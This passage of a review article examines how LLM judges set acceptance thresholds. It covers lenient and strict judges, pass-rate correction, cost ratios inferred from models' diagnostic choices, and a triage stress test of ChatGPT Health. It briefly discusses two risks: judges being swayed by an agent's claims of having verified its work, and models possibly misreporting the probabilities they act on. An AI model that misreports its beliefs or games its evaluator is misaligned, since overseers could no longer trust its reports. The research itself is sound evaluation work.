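Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid items (53.5%) but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. Per 1,000 items, it would make about 21 fewer wrong acceptances and 113 more wrong rejections than a judge that accepts 96% of valid items and rejects 25% of invalid ones. It is the better choice only if a wrong acceptance is more than about five times as bad as a wrong rejection. Combining judges helped a little. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid items, while rejecting any item that at least four judges rejected raised this to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

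*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was also lenient when checking short science answers against ten-point checklists. It gave credit for 10.4% of the points that answers lacked and withheld credit for only 0.1% of the points they contained. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so the wording of those lines may explain some of the leniency.

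LLM judges of computer-use agents show the same tendency. In *OSReward* (2026), most judges were lenient, and every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task as a success. The imbalance is larger when models check their own answers to questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times as high when the answer was wrong as when it was right.

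Other judges err towards rejection. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares an LLM judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that humans accepted and accepted 3% of those that humans rejected. Some of the answers the judge rejected were accurate but underspecified, so it may have applied a narrower definition of a correct answer as well as a stricter threshold.

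Judges with nearly the same accuracy can also make very different errors. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested 60 judge designs that combined ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judged 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the correct answer given in the prompt. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. With a minimal prompt, 81% of the errors were wrong acceptances, compared with 52% when the prompt contained detailed instructions and more examples. A judge with the average accuracy of 96.5% makes 21 errors, of which about 17 would be wrong acceptances with the minimal prompt and about 11 with the detailed one. Reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor the mix of errors.

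The choice of model mattered even more. On items where most but not all designs agreed, GPT-5.5 made only wrong rejections and Gemini 3.7 Flash only wrong acceptances. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so a preference for related models' work might explain some of this difference. The accuracy figures are probably a little high, since Vaugrante and Hagendorff took most of the correct labels from agreement among the judges themselves.

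### How unequal errors distort a pass rate

Evaluations often report the share of answers that a judge accepts as if it were the share of good answers. Write θ for the true share of good answers, q1 for the share of good answers the judge accepts and q0 for the share of bad answers it rejects. The judge accepts some of the good answers and fails to reject some of the bad ones, so the measured pass rate is

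p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Jain and colleagues give q1 = 0.96 and q0 = 0.25 as the limits for most of their judges. A judge at those limits passes 96% of good answers and rejects 25% of bad ones. If 60% of a model's answers are good, the measured pass rate is 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.876. If an improved model gets 90% right, the pass rate is 0.939, so a 30-point improvement shows up as about six points. The judge multiplies every true difference by q0 + q1 − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 0.21 here. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

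*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that an imperfect judge overstates quality when few answers are good and understates it when most are. The judge in this example overstates quality when fewer than about 95% of the answers are good. The strict legal judge in *Beyond Case Law* understates quality, passing 62% where human raters passed 72%.

If the judge's error rates are known, solving the equation for θ removes the bias:

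θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tried it on exam questions with known answers. The judges received each model's reasoning but not its final choice. In maths, the judge Gemma 4 31B passed 71.0% of the answers from a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. With q1 at 0.878 and q0 at 0.764, the formula gives 0.474/0.642 = 0.738, which is the smaller model's true accuracy.

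The correction failed on law questions, where the judge Mistral Large passed 72.3% of Gemma 3's answers though only 33.4% were right. The correction divides by the judge's J, which was only 0.14, and dividing by a small number magnifies any sampling error in the rates. The corrected estimate of the share of right answers was about 2%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 38%.

A judge's error rates can also depend on which model's answers it grades, so rates measured on one model are unsafe for correcting another's results. In biology, Mistral Large accepted 99% of the good answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 75% of those from Gemma 3. Gemma 3 was more accurate (76.6% against 71.8%), yet its measured pass rate was 13 points lower. When Fiedler corrected both models' results with the error rates measured on Qwen, Gemma 3 wrongly appeared 33 points worse.

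A judge can have the right threshold and still produce a biased pass rate. If a wrong acceptance is ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, the judge should reject many answers that are probably good, so the pass rate will tend to understate the share of good answers. An operator can keep the threshold that suits the error costs and correct the pass rate separately, provided J is large enough.

### Criterion shifts unrelated to costs

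A judge's criterion should depend on the costs of its errors and on how common bad answers are. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) that it can also depend on how thoroughly the writer of an answer claims to have checked it. They gave five models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant to a user with several requirements, such as good food and a low price. The recommendation either met every requirement or violated exactly one, and the prompt always included a customer review that revealed the violation. They varied how much of the assistant's work was shown, from nothing to a detailed account of each check, and whether each review named its restaurant.

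When the reviews were unlabelled and there was no record, the judges rejected about 99% of the bad recommendations and 39% of the good ones. With a detailed record, they rejected 100% of the bad and 60% of the good. With rejection counted as a "yes" response, d′ rose slightly, from 2.42 to 2.66, while the criterion fell from 0.28 to −0.25 on the scale Landy uses. The detailed record therefore greatly lowered the judges' threshold for rejection but only slightly improved their ability to tell good recommendations from bad.

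The change was largest for Qwen3-next-80b, whose rate of wrong rejections rose from 58% with no record to 96% with a record that also claimed to have double-checked a requirement. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if good and bad recommendations are equally common, adding the detailed record is worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance is at least about 15 times as bad as a wrong rejection.

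The judge's stated reason for about 60% of these rejections was understandable, namely that a review didn't make clear which restaurant it described. Labeling the reviews eliminated that reason, but detailed records still increased wrong rejections in the three open-weight models, for example from 5% to 30% in Gemma-3-27B. Chen and colleagues think the claims of verification caused the increase, not length alone, partly because the longest record didn't produce the most rejections. But the detailed record was longer than the concise one, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

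Graded examples in the prompt can push a judge towards acceptance. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge on two sets of video questions. When most of the examples showed accepted answers, the judge accepted 86% and 83% of answers, 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points above the human consensus. When most showed rejected answers, its acceptance rate was within 1.5 points of that consensus. Adding more rejected examples may therefore not make a judge much stricter.

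Unsupported remarks about quality tend to have more effect in the other direction. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), judges read a cue saying that an agent had performed badly or well. On four of five datasets, negative cues overturned 28% to 61% of the judges' correct acceptances, and positive cues overturned 5% to 34% of their correct rejections. The pattern reversed on the fifth, a set of coding tasks that agents mostly passed. (Irrelevant cues such as emotional tone can also sway judges that choose between two answers, as Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, but such judges have no threshold for acceptance.)

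### Telling a judge to be strict

An operator who wants fewer wrong acceptances might tell the judge to be strict. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, gave their best small judges several personas, including a strict and a lenient one, and found that accuracy varied by no more than 0.55%. The personas may still have changed the judges' threshold for acceptance. Accuracy also barely changed with Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longer prompts, even though wrong rejections replaced many of the wrong acceptances.

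In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had LLM judges decide whether an AI agent had acted safely. The judges applied either a strict policy, with wording such as "any violation", or a lenient one, with wording such as "clear and significant violations". Switching from strict to lenient changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. Rewording a policy without changing its meaning also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the variation from rerunning the same prompt.

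Judges clearly respond to such wording, but the size of the response is hard to interpret. Many verdicts should have changed, because Weng and colleagues oversampled ambiguous cases, where strict and lenient human labels disagree. The strict and lenient policies also define violations differently. As with stricter moderation policies, then, the changed verdicts don't show that the judges moved their thresholds.

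Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, compared giving a judge an instruction about certainty with changing the threshold. The judge, Qwen3.5-9B, gave a probability that an answer to a factual question was correct. The table shows the judge's errors on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, 83% of which were correct.

| Threshold for accepting | Answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted |
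|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 80% | 13% | 49% |
| 0.798 | 64% | 26% | 18% |
| 0.940 | 49% | 42% | 6% |
| 0.982 | 37% | 56% | 2% |

Yue and Vance told the judge to say yes only if the answer "is fully correct and you are certain of it". With the threshold at 0.5, the judge still accepted 76% of the answers, compared with 80% under the standard prompt. Raising the threshold to 0.94 reduced acceptance to 49%. The instruction helped somewhat, since most of the answers it newly excluded did not match the answer key, but the judge remained far less strict than "certain" suggests.

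The judge's probabilities were informative enough to support a much larger adjustment. The table implies that about 67% of the answers scored between 0.5 and 0.798 were right, and about 87% of those between 0.798 and 0.940. Of the four thresholds, 0.5 is best if a wrong acceptance is less than about twice as bad as a wrong rejection. If it is about 2 to 6.5 times as bad, 0.798 is best. The best threshold is 0.940 from about 6.5 to 17 times, and 0.982 above that.

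A strict judge can make more errors on some topics than on others, and its average error rate doesn't show this. Yue and Vance raised the thresholds of four judges until each accepted only 35% of the answers. The judges then accepted 54% to 92% of correct answers about the capitals of present-day countries, but only 13% to 45% of correct answers about the capitals of former states such as the Roman Empire. After Yue and Vance used the Qwen judge's verdicts to train Llama to say "I don't know" when unsure, Llama refused to name 98% of the former states' capitals it had known.

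Describing the consequences of a verdict can even shift a judge's verdicts in the wrong direction. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told safety judges that high scores would lead to the evaluated model being deployed to millions of users. This makes it worse to pass a harmful response, so the judges should have become stricter. Instead, on one benchmark, the share of subtly harmful responses flagged fell by 4 to 10 percentage points for all three judges. The message also described a reward for the evaluated model, so the experiment does not isolate reasoning about costs.

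None of these instructions gives a numerical cost ratio. *DATUM* (2026) uses one, but for scoring verifiers of spatial reasoning. It sets the cost of a wrong acceptance at ten times that of a human review. Everything the verifier rejects or leaves undecided goes to human review. A review costs the same whether or not it finds a mistake, so accepting has the lower expected cost only when the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 10.

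### Screening titles and abstracts

A systematic review tries to find every study that meets stated criteria, such as all trials of one drug for one disease. Reviewers search databases, screen the titles and abstracts, and read the remaining papers in full. Wrongly excluding a record during screening is usually much worse than wrongly including one, because the review loses a study, which may change its conclusion. After a wrong inclusion, someone has to read a paper and discard it.

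Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 2%, or 200, are relevant. The table compares two hypothetical screening thresholds with reading everything.

| Screening | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Studies missed | Irrelevant papers read | Extra reads per additional study found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | 95% | 20% | 10 | 1,960 | – |
| More lenient threshold | 99% | 40% | 2 | 3,920 | 245 |
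| Read everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 9,800 | 2,940 |

Moving from the stricter to the more lenient threshold catches 8 more relevant studies but adds 1,960 reads of irrelevant papers. That is worthwhile if missing a study is worse than reading 245 irrelevant papers. Finding the last two studies by reading everything takes another 2,940 such reads per study, so even a reviewer who strongly dislikes missing studies might stop before that. The tradeoff also depends on the base rate. The more lenient threshold would add 45 irrelevant reads per extra study found if 10% of the records were relevant, and 995 if 0.5% were.

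Reviewers can set a language model's threshold for including a record in several ways. A plain prompt lists the criteria and asks for "include" or "exclude", which leaves the threshold to the model. If the model includes only records that are more likely than not to be relevant, that threshold gives missing a relevant study the same weight as reading an irrelevant one.

Another option is to tell the model to include a record when unsure. This correctly favors inclusion but doesn't set a threshold. At a cost ratio of 245:1, the threshold is 1/246, or about 0.4%, so the model should include a record with a 2% chance of being relevant. But a model that is 98% confident a record is irrelevant isn't unsure in the ordinary sense. A model that treated "unsure" as any chance of relevance above 20% would be following the instruction reasonably, but it would be acting as if missing a relevant study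 were only four times as bad as reading an irrelevant one.

The reviewer can also ask for a graded relevance score and use records that people have already labelled to choose the cut-off. The reviewer can then move the cut-off without changing the prompt, even if the scores are poorly calibrated. A coarse scale limits the choice of cut-offs, and a five-point scale allows only four. If some relevant records get the lowest score, the reviewer can recover them only by including every record.

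The main difficulty in testing a cut-off is finding enough relevant records, and a small pilot has too few to show whether the cut-off catches 95% or 99% of them. A random sample of 500 records at a 2% base rate contains about ten relevant ones. Even if the screener catches all ten, its true-positive rate could plausibly be as low as 74%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 95%, the screener would have to catch 59 relevant records out of 59, which requires labelling about 3,000 records. Showing that the rate is above 99% would take about 300 relevant records, or 15,000 labels, which is more records than the whole search returned.

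Yue and Vance's results suggest that a threshold would give a reviewer more control than an instruction. Their instruction changed the judge's acceptance rate by 4 percentage points, while the thresholds they tried changed it by up to 43. But their judge graded short factual answers that were mostly right, whereas a screener has to find a few relevant records among thousands of irrelevant ones.

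## Diagnosis experiments that infer a model's cost ratio from its choices

Error rates alone can't separate what a model believes about its cases from how it weighs the two errors. Economists have the same problem with people. Someone who buys no flood insurance may think floods unlikely, or may not mind the loss much. An economist who also knows how likely that person thinks a flood is can infer something about the person's preferences from the choice. Economists call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to infer the cost ratios behind language models' diagnoses.

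### Reading a cost ratio off a switching point

The method needs two answers about each patient, a probability that the patient has the condition and a decision. They come from separate queries, so the model can't adjust one to fit the other. Suppose a model gives these answers for six patients:

| Elicited probability | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

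The model switches from no to yes somewhere between 0.18 and 0.22. Solving the threshold formula for the costs gives

cFN / cFP = (1 − p∗) / p∗

so a threshold of 0.20 corresponds to a ratio of 0.80/0.20 = 4. The model acts as if a miss were four times as bad as a false alarm. The six decisions leave some room, since a threshold of 0.18 would give 4.6 and one of 0.22 would give 3.5. The same uncertainty matters more at low thresholds. A model that switches somewhere between 0.04 and 0.06 could have any ratio from about 16 to 24.

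### Fitting noisy choices

Real decisions rarely switch this cleanly. A model may diagnose one patient at 0.15 and clear another at 0.25. Yamin and colleagues therefore use a logit model, a standard tool in economics, in which an action becomes more likely as its expected cost falls relative to the alternatives. With two actions, the probability of a yes is

Pr(yes) = exp(−(1 − p) × cFP / β) / [exp(−(1 − p) × cFP / β) + exp(−p × cFN / β)]

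where β is the amount of noise in the choices. Take β = 1, a false alarm that costs 5 and a miss that costs 20. At p = 0.2 both actions have an expected cost of 4, so the model says yes half the time. At p = 0.3 a yes costs 3.5 and a no costs 6, and the chance of a yes is 92%. At p = 0.1 it is 8%.

The fitting finds the costs that make the model's decisions most probable. If a model said yes at 0.3 and no at 0.1, costs of 5 and 20 give this pair of decisions a probability of 0.85. Costs of 5 and 5 give it a probability of 0.12, so a cost ratio of 4:1 explains the decisions better than 1:1. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) fits the same kind of statistical model to emergency referrals.

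Only the ratio of the costs describes how a model weighs the two errors. Doubling both costs and β leaves every choice probability the same, so no set of decisions can distinguish the two versions. Yamin and colleagues follow the usual practice of fixing β at 1, so the size of the fitted costs reflects how consistent the choices are. Costs of 1 and 4 give the same threshold as costs of 5 and 20, but a lower chance of a yes at p = 0.3, only 62%. The smaller costs mean that the model follows its threshold less closely, not that it treats errors as less serious.

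The experiments also allow a third action, deferral, which has the same cost whether or not the patient is ill. If a false alarm costs 1, a miss 4 and a deferral 0.4, answering no has the lowest expected cost when the probability of illness is below 0.1, answering yes when it is above 0.6, and deferring in between. These two thresholds determine the costs of a deferral and a miss relative to a false alarm. At 0.6, answering yes and deferring have the same expected cost, so a deferral costs 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 times as much as a false alarm. At 0.1, answering no and deferring have the same expected cost, so a miss costs 0.4/0.1 = 4 times as much as a false alarm.

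This calculation is sensitive to small changes in the thresholds if a model defers almost every time. Suppose it says yes only when the probability of disease is above 0.98, which implies that a deferral costs 0.02 times as much as a false alarm. If it says no only below 0.01, a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, but if it says no below 0.04, a miss costs half as much. Few patients fall between 0.01 and 0.04, yet where the threshold lies in that range determines which error appears worse.

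### Four conditions and four model configurations

Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, all from 2025, and ran GPT-5 at both high and minimal reasoning effort. The models diagnosed structural heart disease, diabetes (including prediabetes), fever in children and colic in crying infants. The heart cases come from hospital records, the diabetes cases from a US health survey, and the fever and colic cases from probability models that clinicians specified. Each case briefly describes a patient, such as a man aged 50 to 64 with an abnormal electrocardiogram.

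The baseline prompt mentions no costs. It asks whether the model can make a decision about the patient, and then what it would decide if it had to. If the model answers no to the first question, that counts as a deferral. Other versions of the prompt add the costs of a false positive, a false negative and a deferral, or add a probability that the patient has the condition.

In every version, the prompt defines a yes as meaning that the patient "is likely to" have the condition, which can conflict with the stated costs. Suppose a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, deferring has a high cost, and the patient has a 20% chance of diabetes. Minimising expected cost requires a yes, but a model that follows the definition literally should answer no, because 20% isn't likely. Its threshold would be near 0.5 and its implied cost ratio near 1:1, regardless of the relative harm it assigned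 to each error. This conflict may explain some of the failures to follow stated costs.

### Self-reported cost ratios

Asking a model for its cost ratio would be much simpler than inferring it. Yamin and colleagues asked in two ways, once about the condition in general and once about a specific patient. They combined the reported costs with the elicited probabilities to find the action with the lowest expected cost in each case, then counted how often the model had taken it. They did the same with the costs inferred from the model's choices. The table shows the rates of agreement, averaged over the four conditions.

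| Model | General self-report | Self-report for the patient | Inferred from baseline choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

Giving the models the patient's details barely improved agreement, and it made agreement worse for DeepSeek-R1. All the models tended to report a higher ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost than their decisions implied. Both versions of GPT-5 also tended to overstate the cost of deferring. If a model's stated costs for a deferral and a false alarm are equal, it should never defer, because one of the two diagnoses always has a lower expected cost. Yet several models deferred in almost every baseline case for some conditions.

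The inferred costs have an advantage because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions used to test them. With only two ratios to fit, that advantage is probably small. A larger problem is that a model can show high agreement while hardly distinguishing between patients. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its inferred costs in 98.6% of the diabetes cases and its self-reported costs in none, probably because it deferred almost every time, as a near-zero deferral cost predicts. Excluding the diabetes cases, its average agreement is 77% with inferred costs and 32% with general self-reports, so the gap remains large.

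Llama's inferred costs don't clearly predict its decisions better than its self-reported costs do. The self-reports for specific patients matched more decisions for heart disease (68% against 50%), colic (62% against 60%) and fever (70% against 60%). This is possible because the logit fit maximises the probability of the decisions, not the number of exact matches. But when costs fitted to a model's decisions predict them no better than the costs it reports when asked, neither set describes the model well. Llama's 61% average in the table is raised by diabetes, where the inferred costs matched 75% of decisions.

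The self-reports are answers to prompts about what the relative costs should be, and the general prompt presents this as a decision for designing a clinical support system. They are therefore more an opinion about good medical practice than a description of the model's own behaviour. A doctor could sincerely say that a miss should count ten times as much as a false alarm and still be too reluctant to diagnose. This reading makes the mismatch between the self-reports and the model's choices less of a failure of self-knowledge, but an operator still can't learn a model's threshold by asking for its view of the costs.

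In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) found a similar gap outside diagnosis, between the general principles that models endorsed and the choices the same models made in specific scenarios. Small changes in context were enough to make the choices depart from the principles.

### How far stated costs move the implied ratio

The baseline prompt states no costs, so a model's choices show only its default cost ratio, and no ratio is correct. When the prompt does state the costs, the ratio implied by the model's choices should equal the stated one. Yamin and colleagues measured what fraction of the distance from the baseline ratio to the stated one each model covered. They counted distance in doublings, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 counts the same as going from 4:1 to 8:1.

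Suppose the baseline ratio is 2:1 and the prompt states 8:1, two doublings away. The possible results look like this:

| Implied ratio after the instruction | Progress towards 8:1 | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | −50% | Wrong direction |
| 4:1 | 50% | Undershoots |
| 8:1 | 100% | On target |
| 16:1 | 150% | Overshoots |

Anything from 80% to 120% counts as approximately on target, which in this example means a ratio between about 6:1 and 10.6:1.

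Implied ratios usually moved in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to approximately match the target, and its ratios moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's ratios moved in the wrong direction in 25.0% of settings and undershot more often than any other model's. DeepSeek-R1's ratios moved in the wrong direction most often, and Llama's were the most likely to overshoot.

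More reasoning therefore seems to help GPT-5, but DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model, and its inferred cost ratios moved in the wrong direction most often. The ratio of misses to false alarms moved in the wrong direction more often than the ratio of deferrals to false alarms. Adjusting how readily they defer seems easier for the models than adjusting which error they avoid.

Some of the wrong-direction results may be less serious than they look. If a model's baseline is already 7:1 and the prompt states 8:1, a shift to 6:1 counts as −115% progress, even though the threshold would have moved only from 0.125 to 0.143, when it should have moved to 0.111. Baseline ratios are also poorly determined for models that mostly defer at baseline. Neither problem would explain why ratios so often fell well short of the target or went well past it.

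When models were given costs, 74% to 77% of their decisions, depending on the model, matched the cost ratios inferred from those same decisions. This shows only that the decisions were moderately consistent with some set of costs, not necessarily the stated ones. A model given a 10:1 cost ratio would still score well if it consistently acted on a 3:1 ratio.

### Predicting the benefit of a cost instruction

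If the inferred costs describe a model well, they should also predict how much an instruction would help. Yamin and colleagues simulated a perfectly consistent decision-maker with the model's elicited probabilities and baseline implied costs. They then replaced the implied costs with the stated ones and calculated how much the total cost of errors and deferrals would fall, based on which patients had the condition. If the simulated total fell from 200 to 120, for example, the predicted reduction would be 40%. They compared the predicted reduction with the one the instruction actually achieved.

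The correlation between predicted and realised gains was 0.56. Models whose baseline costs were further from the stated ones, in ways that affected their decisions, tended to improve more when told the costs. But the predictions account for only about a third of the variation in the gains (0.56² ≈ 0.31).

A second simulation replaced the baseline costs with the costs implied by the model's decisions after the instruction, which raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.91. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the simpler prediction goes wrong mainly because models adopt the stated costs imperfectly, and less because their decisions are erratic. This is plausible, but the higher correlation is partly built in, because the post-instruction costs are inferred from the same decisions whose results they are used to predict. An operator who wants to know in advance whether an instruction will work can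 use only the simpler prediction.

### Supplying a probability also changes the implied costs

A model might fail to apply the costs because it has no clear estimate of the risk. In another version of the experiment, the prompt stated no costs but gave the probability that the patient had the condition. This was either the true probability, calculated from the data, or the model's own estimate from the separate query.

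Decisions became much more consistent when the prompt included an explicit probability. When this was the true probability, 90% to 99% of decisions matched the costs inferred from them. When it was the model's own estimate, 85% to 100% did. With its own estimates, GPT-5 with high reasoning reached 100% in every condition, exactly as a decision-maker with fixed thresholds would.

However, they weren't the same thresholds as before. The models deferred less, so the implied cost of deferring rose relative to the costs of the errors. A probability says nothing about how bad a missed diagnosis or a delay would be, so in theory it should change a decision only by changing the estimated risk. The result is most striking for the model's own estimate, which the model had produced from the same description of the patient. (The prompt says that the probability "has been estimated", without saying by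 whom. A model might reasonably take the number for independent evidence and feel more entitled to decide.)

This side effect also made the benefit of better probabilities hard to predict. Yamin and colleagues simulated replacing a model's elicited probabilities with the true ones while keeping its baseline costs. The predicted gains had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual gains, so cases with larger predicted gains tended, if anything, to improve less. When the simulation also used the costs implied by the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75, though this figure has the same built-in advantage as the 0.91. Adding a risk score to a prompt is therefore likely to change the model's threshold too, even if the score is accurate.

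### Whether the elicited probability is the one the model acts on

All of these ratios depend on the probabilities the model reports. Suppose a model starts diagnosing patients when its reported probability reaches 0.2, which implies a cost ratio of 4:1. If it reports 0.2 in cases where it acts on a probability of 0.4, the real ratio is only 1.5:1, even though its decisions are the same.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, an earlier paper by a group that included all four researchers, checked the elicited probabilities for the same models and conditions by testing whether the decisions contain information that the reported probabilities leave out. For example, suppose a model gave each of a group of patients a 0.3 probability of being ill. If 40% of those it diagnosed were ill, compared with 20% of those it cleared, its decisions would contain such information.

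The elicited probabilities failed this test in all 16 combinations of model and condition. Recalibrating them didn't help, because patients who shared a reported probability still shared one afterwards. Adding the language model's decision to a statistical model that predicted illness from the reported probability reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other three. The reduction was largest for heart disease (16%) and smallest for fever (2%).

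A model can fail this test even if its reported probability is related to its decisions. If it acts on a steady internal estimate but reports that estimate with some random error, or rounds it to the nearest tenth, its decisions will contain information that the reported probability lacks. The group's other main test looks for a connection more directly. It checks whether choices shift towards diagnosis as the reported probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others, the data were consistent with either a shift towards diagnosis or no shift. Only Llama's decisions about fever clearly violated the pattern. The results were weakest for diabetes, as expected if some models deferred almost regardless of the patient.

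The models' probabilities were also inconsistent. For example, if a patient is equally likely to have high or normal blood pressure, and the chance of diabetes is 0.4 with high pressure and 0.2 with normal pressure, then the chance should be 0.3 when the pressure is unknown. The models typically broke this rule by much more than a statistical model trained on the data did, and none was consistently better than the rest. Incoherent probabilities can still guide decisions, though, so this result doesn't undermine the cost ratios in the same way.

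#### How much the cost ratios depend on the elicited probabilities

Random error in the reported probabilities has little effect on Yamin and colleagues' estimates. When they added random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, the median baseline cost ratios changed by at most 2.5%. When they replaced a single reported probability with the average of five, the median ratios changed by less than 2%.

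They also asked for probabilities with the costs stated in the prompt, which tests whether the probabilities stay the same when only the costs change. They nearly did for GPT-5 with high reasoning, whose estimates typically differed by 0.11 from those it gave without costs, compared with 0.09 between repeats of the same cost-free prompt. The difference was 0.22 compared with 0.10 for Llama, and 0.16 compared with 0.09 for DeepSeek-R1. Except for Llama, stating the costs also made the probabilities a poorer summary of what the decisions revealed. The code reviewers' estimates in *When Policies Change Probabilities* also became less useful when the prompt stated a cost.

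Using these cost-influenced probabilities to infer the ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost changed it modestly for three of the models, by a median of 0.12 to 0.20, but by a median of 0.59 for Llama. Llama's probability estimates also changed markedly when the prompt merely said that they would be scored for accuracy. Its cost ratios are the least trustworthy of the four because its probabilities depend so much on the wording of the prompt.

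None of these checks would detect a consistent distortion, such as a model that always reports half the probability it acts on. Noise that pushes some reports up and others down largely cancels out, but halving every report changes the implied cost ratio at every threshold. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* proves that, without assumptions about the model's preferences, an outside observer can learn nothing more from reported probabilities, decisions and outcomes than its two main tests reveal. A model that passes them could still be deliberately misreporting, because passing shows only that a decision-maker who held the reported beliefs *could* have made the same choices.

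A consistent distortion in a model's reported probabilities would affect some of Yamin and colleagues' results more than others. If the reports always rise with the beliefs the model acts on, a fall in the reported threshold still means a fall in the real one. The experiments can therefore show whether an instruction made a model more or less willing to diagnose. Judging whether the model then undershot or overshot a stated ratio of 10:1 requires accurate probabilities, and so does the finding that models exaggerate their cost ratios. A model that reported inflated probabilities would appear to have a higher threshold, and so a lower cost ratio, than it really did.

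## Emergency triage with stated costs

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. A missed emergency can kill, while an unnecessary trip to the emergency department mostly wastes time and money. The decision is simpler than the ones in the diagnosis experiments, because each patient either should or shouldn't go to the emergency department now. The main experiment with stated costs reuses cases from a stress test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026.

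### The stress test of ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 medical scenarios, each written in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. Three physicians assigned each of these 60 vignettes to one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. Each vignette had 16 variants, for a total of 960 responses. The variants differed in the patient's race and sex, whether the patient repeated someone else's misleading opinion, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance.

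In 33 of the 64 responses to clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also told 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, but it sent none of them to the emergency department.

The 64 emergency responses come from only four vignettes, which describe two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood).

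| Emergency | Missed, with test results | Missed, symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| DKA | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and it missed none in 128 responses. With these included, the miss rate falls from 52% to 17%, so the headline figure depends heavily on which emergencies are tested.

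The tool's explanations of its asthma advice look like those of a classifier with too high a threshold. One noted an early sign of failing breathing, then added that the "findings don't prove immediate respiratory failure". If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, a patient should go to hospital long before anything is proved. The DKA errors look more like a gap in knowledge. The tool recognised early or mild DKA but recommended care outside hospital, apparently treating it as ordinary high blood sugar. (A model's written explanation may not describe what determined its answer, so this is weak evidence in both cases.)

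An unnecessary trip is worse for someone without insurance or transport, so the obstacles to care conveyed error costs indirectly. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that these obstacles had no significant effect on triage, but their confidence intervals were too wide to rule out a large effect.

### Replies from OpenAI and other researchers

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company told Medical Economics that the tool is for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-5-mini, the model used in the stress test. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that free users of the health feature get GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users get GPT-5.6 Sol.

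The most detailed reply came from Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran the same 60 vignettes, without the demographic and other variations, on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompt, which requires a letter from A to D and forbids clarifying questions, the models under-triaged 17% of emergencies, and every miss was the asthma case without test results. The researchers then rewrote the cases in a patient's voice. On these versions, the models under-triaged 50% of emergencies when they answered in free text, but 21% when they had to answer with a letter.

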